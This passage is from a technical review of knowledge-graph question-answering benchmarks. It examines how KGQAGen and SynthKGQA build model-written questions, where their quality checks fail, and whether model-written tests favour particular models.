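| GPT-4.1 | 57.0 | – | – |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that finding the right triples is the main bottleneck. The last column overstates what better search could achieve, because the supporting triples are a short list that normally contains the answer and little else, and a model can often pick the answer from it without following the whole path.

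The query check also confirms only that the query returns the proposed answers, not that it means the same as the question. One faulty question asks which artist created a work about the transit of Mercury, but its gold answer is the painting. The paper describes the check inconsistently, requiring identical sets of answers in the main text but accepting any overlap in an appendix.

### SynthKGQA

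*Ground-Truth Subgraphs for Better Training and Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Augmented LLMs* (Cattaneo, Luschi and Justus, 2025) describes a similar program, SynthKGQA. GPT-4.1 receives part of a graph and writes a question that requires an exact number of its triples. It also lists these triples, which form the ground-truth subgraph, and every entity named in the question. The program runs a query to find all valid answers, and another language model rewords the question.

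GTSQA has 30,477 training and 1,622 test questions built from Wikidata. No answer to a test question is also an answer to a training question. Of the test questions, 47.3% have a subgraph shape that is absent from training, and 37.2% use a relation that is absent from training. However, the published counts imply that 1,580 of the 5,665 entities in the test set also occur in training.

The subgraph lets evaluators score the search separately from the answer. One question asks which genre a painter shares with a painting in the Russian Museum. PoG retrieved a triple containing the correct genre, but only one of the four triples needed to establish that the painting shares it. If only the answer were scored, PoG could have received credit for a lucky choice.

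Before ground-truth subgraphs existed, researchers often trained search systems on the shortest paths between the entities named in a question and its answer, but these paths can be misleading. For example, a system asked for the canonization status of Gregory the Illuminator's grandchild should follow three links to "saint", but the shortest path has only one link because Gregory was a saint himself. Training on the ground-truth subgraphs instead raised the scores of three systems by 3 to 7 points. However, as with other reference paths, a ground-truth subgraph may not be the only valid route to the answer.

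Cattaneo and colleagues also check whether every entity in a question is needed to answer it. One training question is which instrument both Yehonatan Geffen's child and Francis Lickerish play. Wikidata lists only the guitar for Lickerish, so the part about Geffen is unnecessary. About 26% of the training questions have a redundant part like this, and none of the test questions do. The check uses only the graph, so a language model might still guess an answer from part of a test question.

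To check quality, two people rated each of 150 test questions. Both found only minor fluency problems, or none, in 92% of the questions, and they never both found a serious fault in the same question.

Cattaneo and colleagues found two problems with the KGQAGen benchmark. First, the graph-search systems started from the entity that KGQAGen had used to sample the triples. This entity often gives away the answer and may not appear in the question, so the middle column of the KGQAGen table is hard to interpret. Second, 9.4% of the test questions contain their own answer. A sample of 300 should therefore include about 28 such questions, but Zhang and colleagues reported only two. Either they missed most of them or they didn't consider every mention of the answer a fault.

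### Do model-written questions remove template bias?

Language models can word the same relation in many ways and combine facts in patterns that nobody wrote in advance, so a system can no longer score well just by matching questions to a short list of templates. Storing a query with each question lets the builder update the answers when the graph changes.

However, the new wording can favour particular models. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, had models write and score tests, mainly of machine translation. Each model ranked itself first, even when the other models ranked it lower. Writing the test and judging the answers both contributed to this bias, and instructions to vary the texts did not remove it. *Silencer* (2025) finds that the direction of the bias can vary, since some models do worse than expected on model-written tests.

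The bias may be weaker for factual questions, because the gold answer comes from a graph. In the KGQAGen results, GPT-4.1 wrote the questions and also had the highest score of any model working alone. But it was among the newest models tested, so the result doesn't show whether writing the questions helped.

Cattaneo and colleagues acknowledge that their questions may retain the style of the models that wrote them, and point out that templates and human writers have their own biases. Free wording also makes the four-cell design harder to apply, because there are no templates to hold out.

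A builder can combine the methods by using a program to choose the triples and the split, then asking about each test triple in several wordings: a template seen in training, a template held out from training, and versions written by two unrelated language models and a person. If one model outscores the others only on the questions it wrote, the wording is a likely cause. People should check a sample of each version against the query to catch rewordings that change the meaning.
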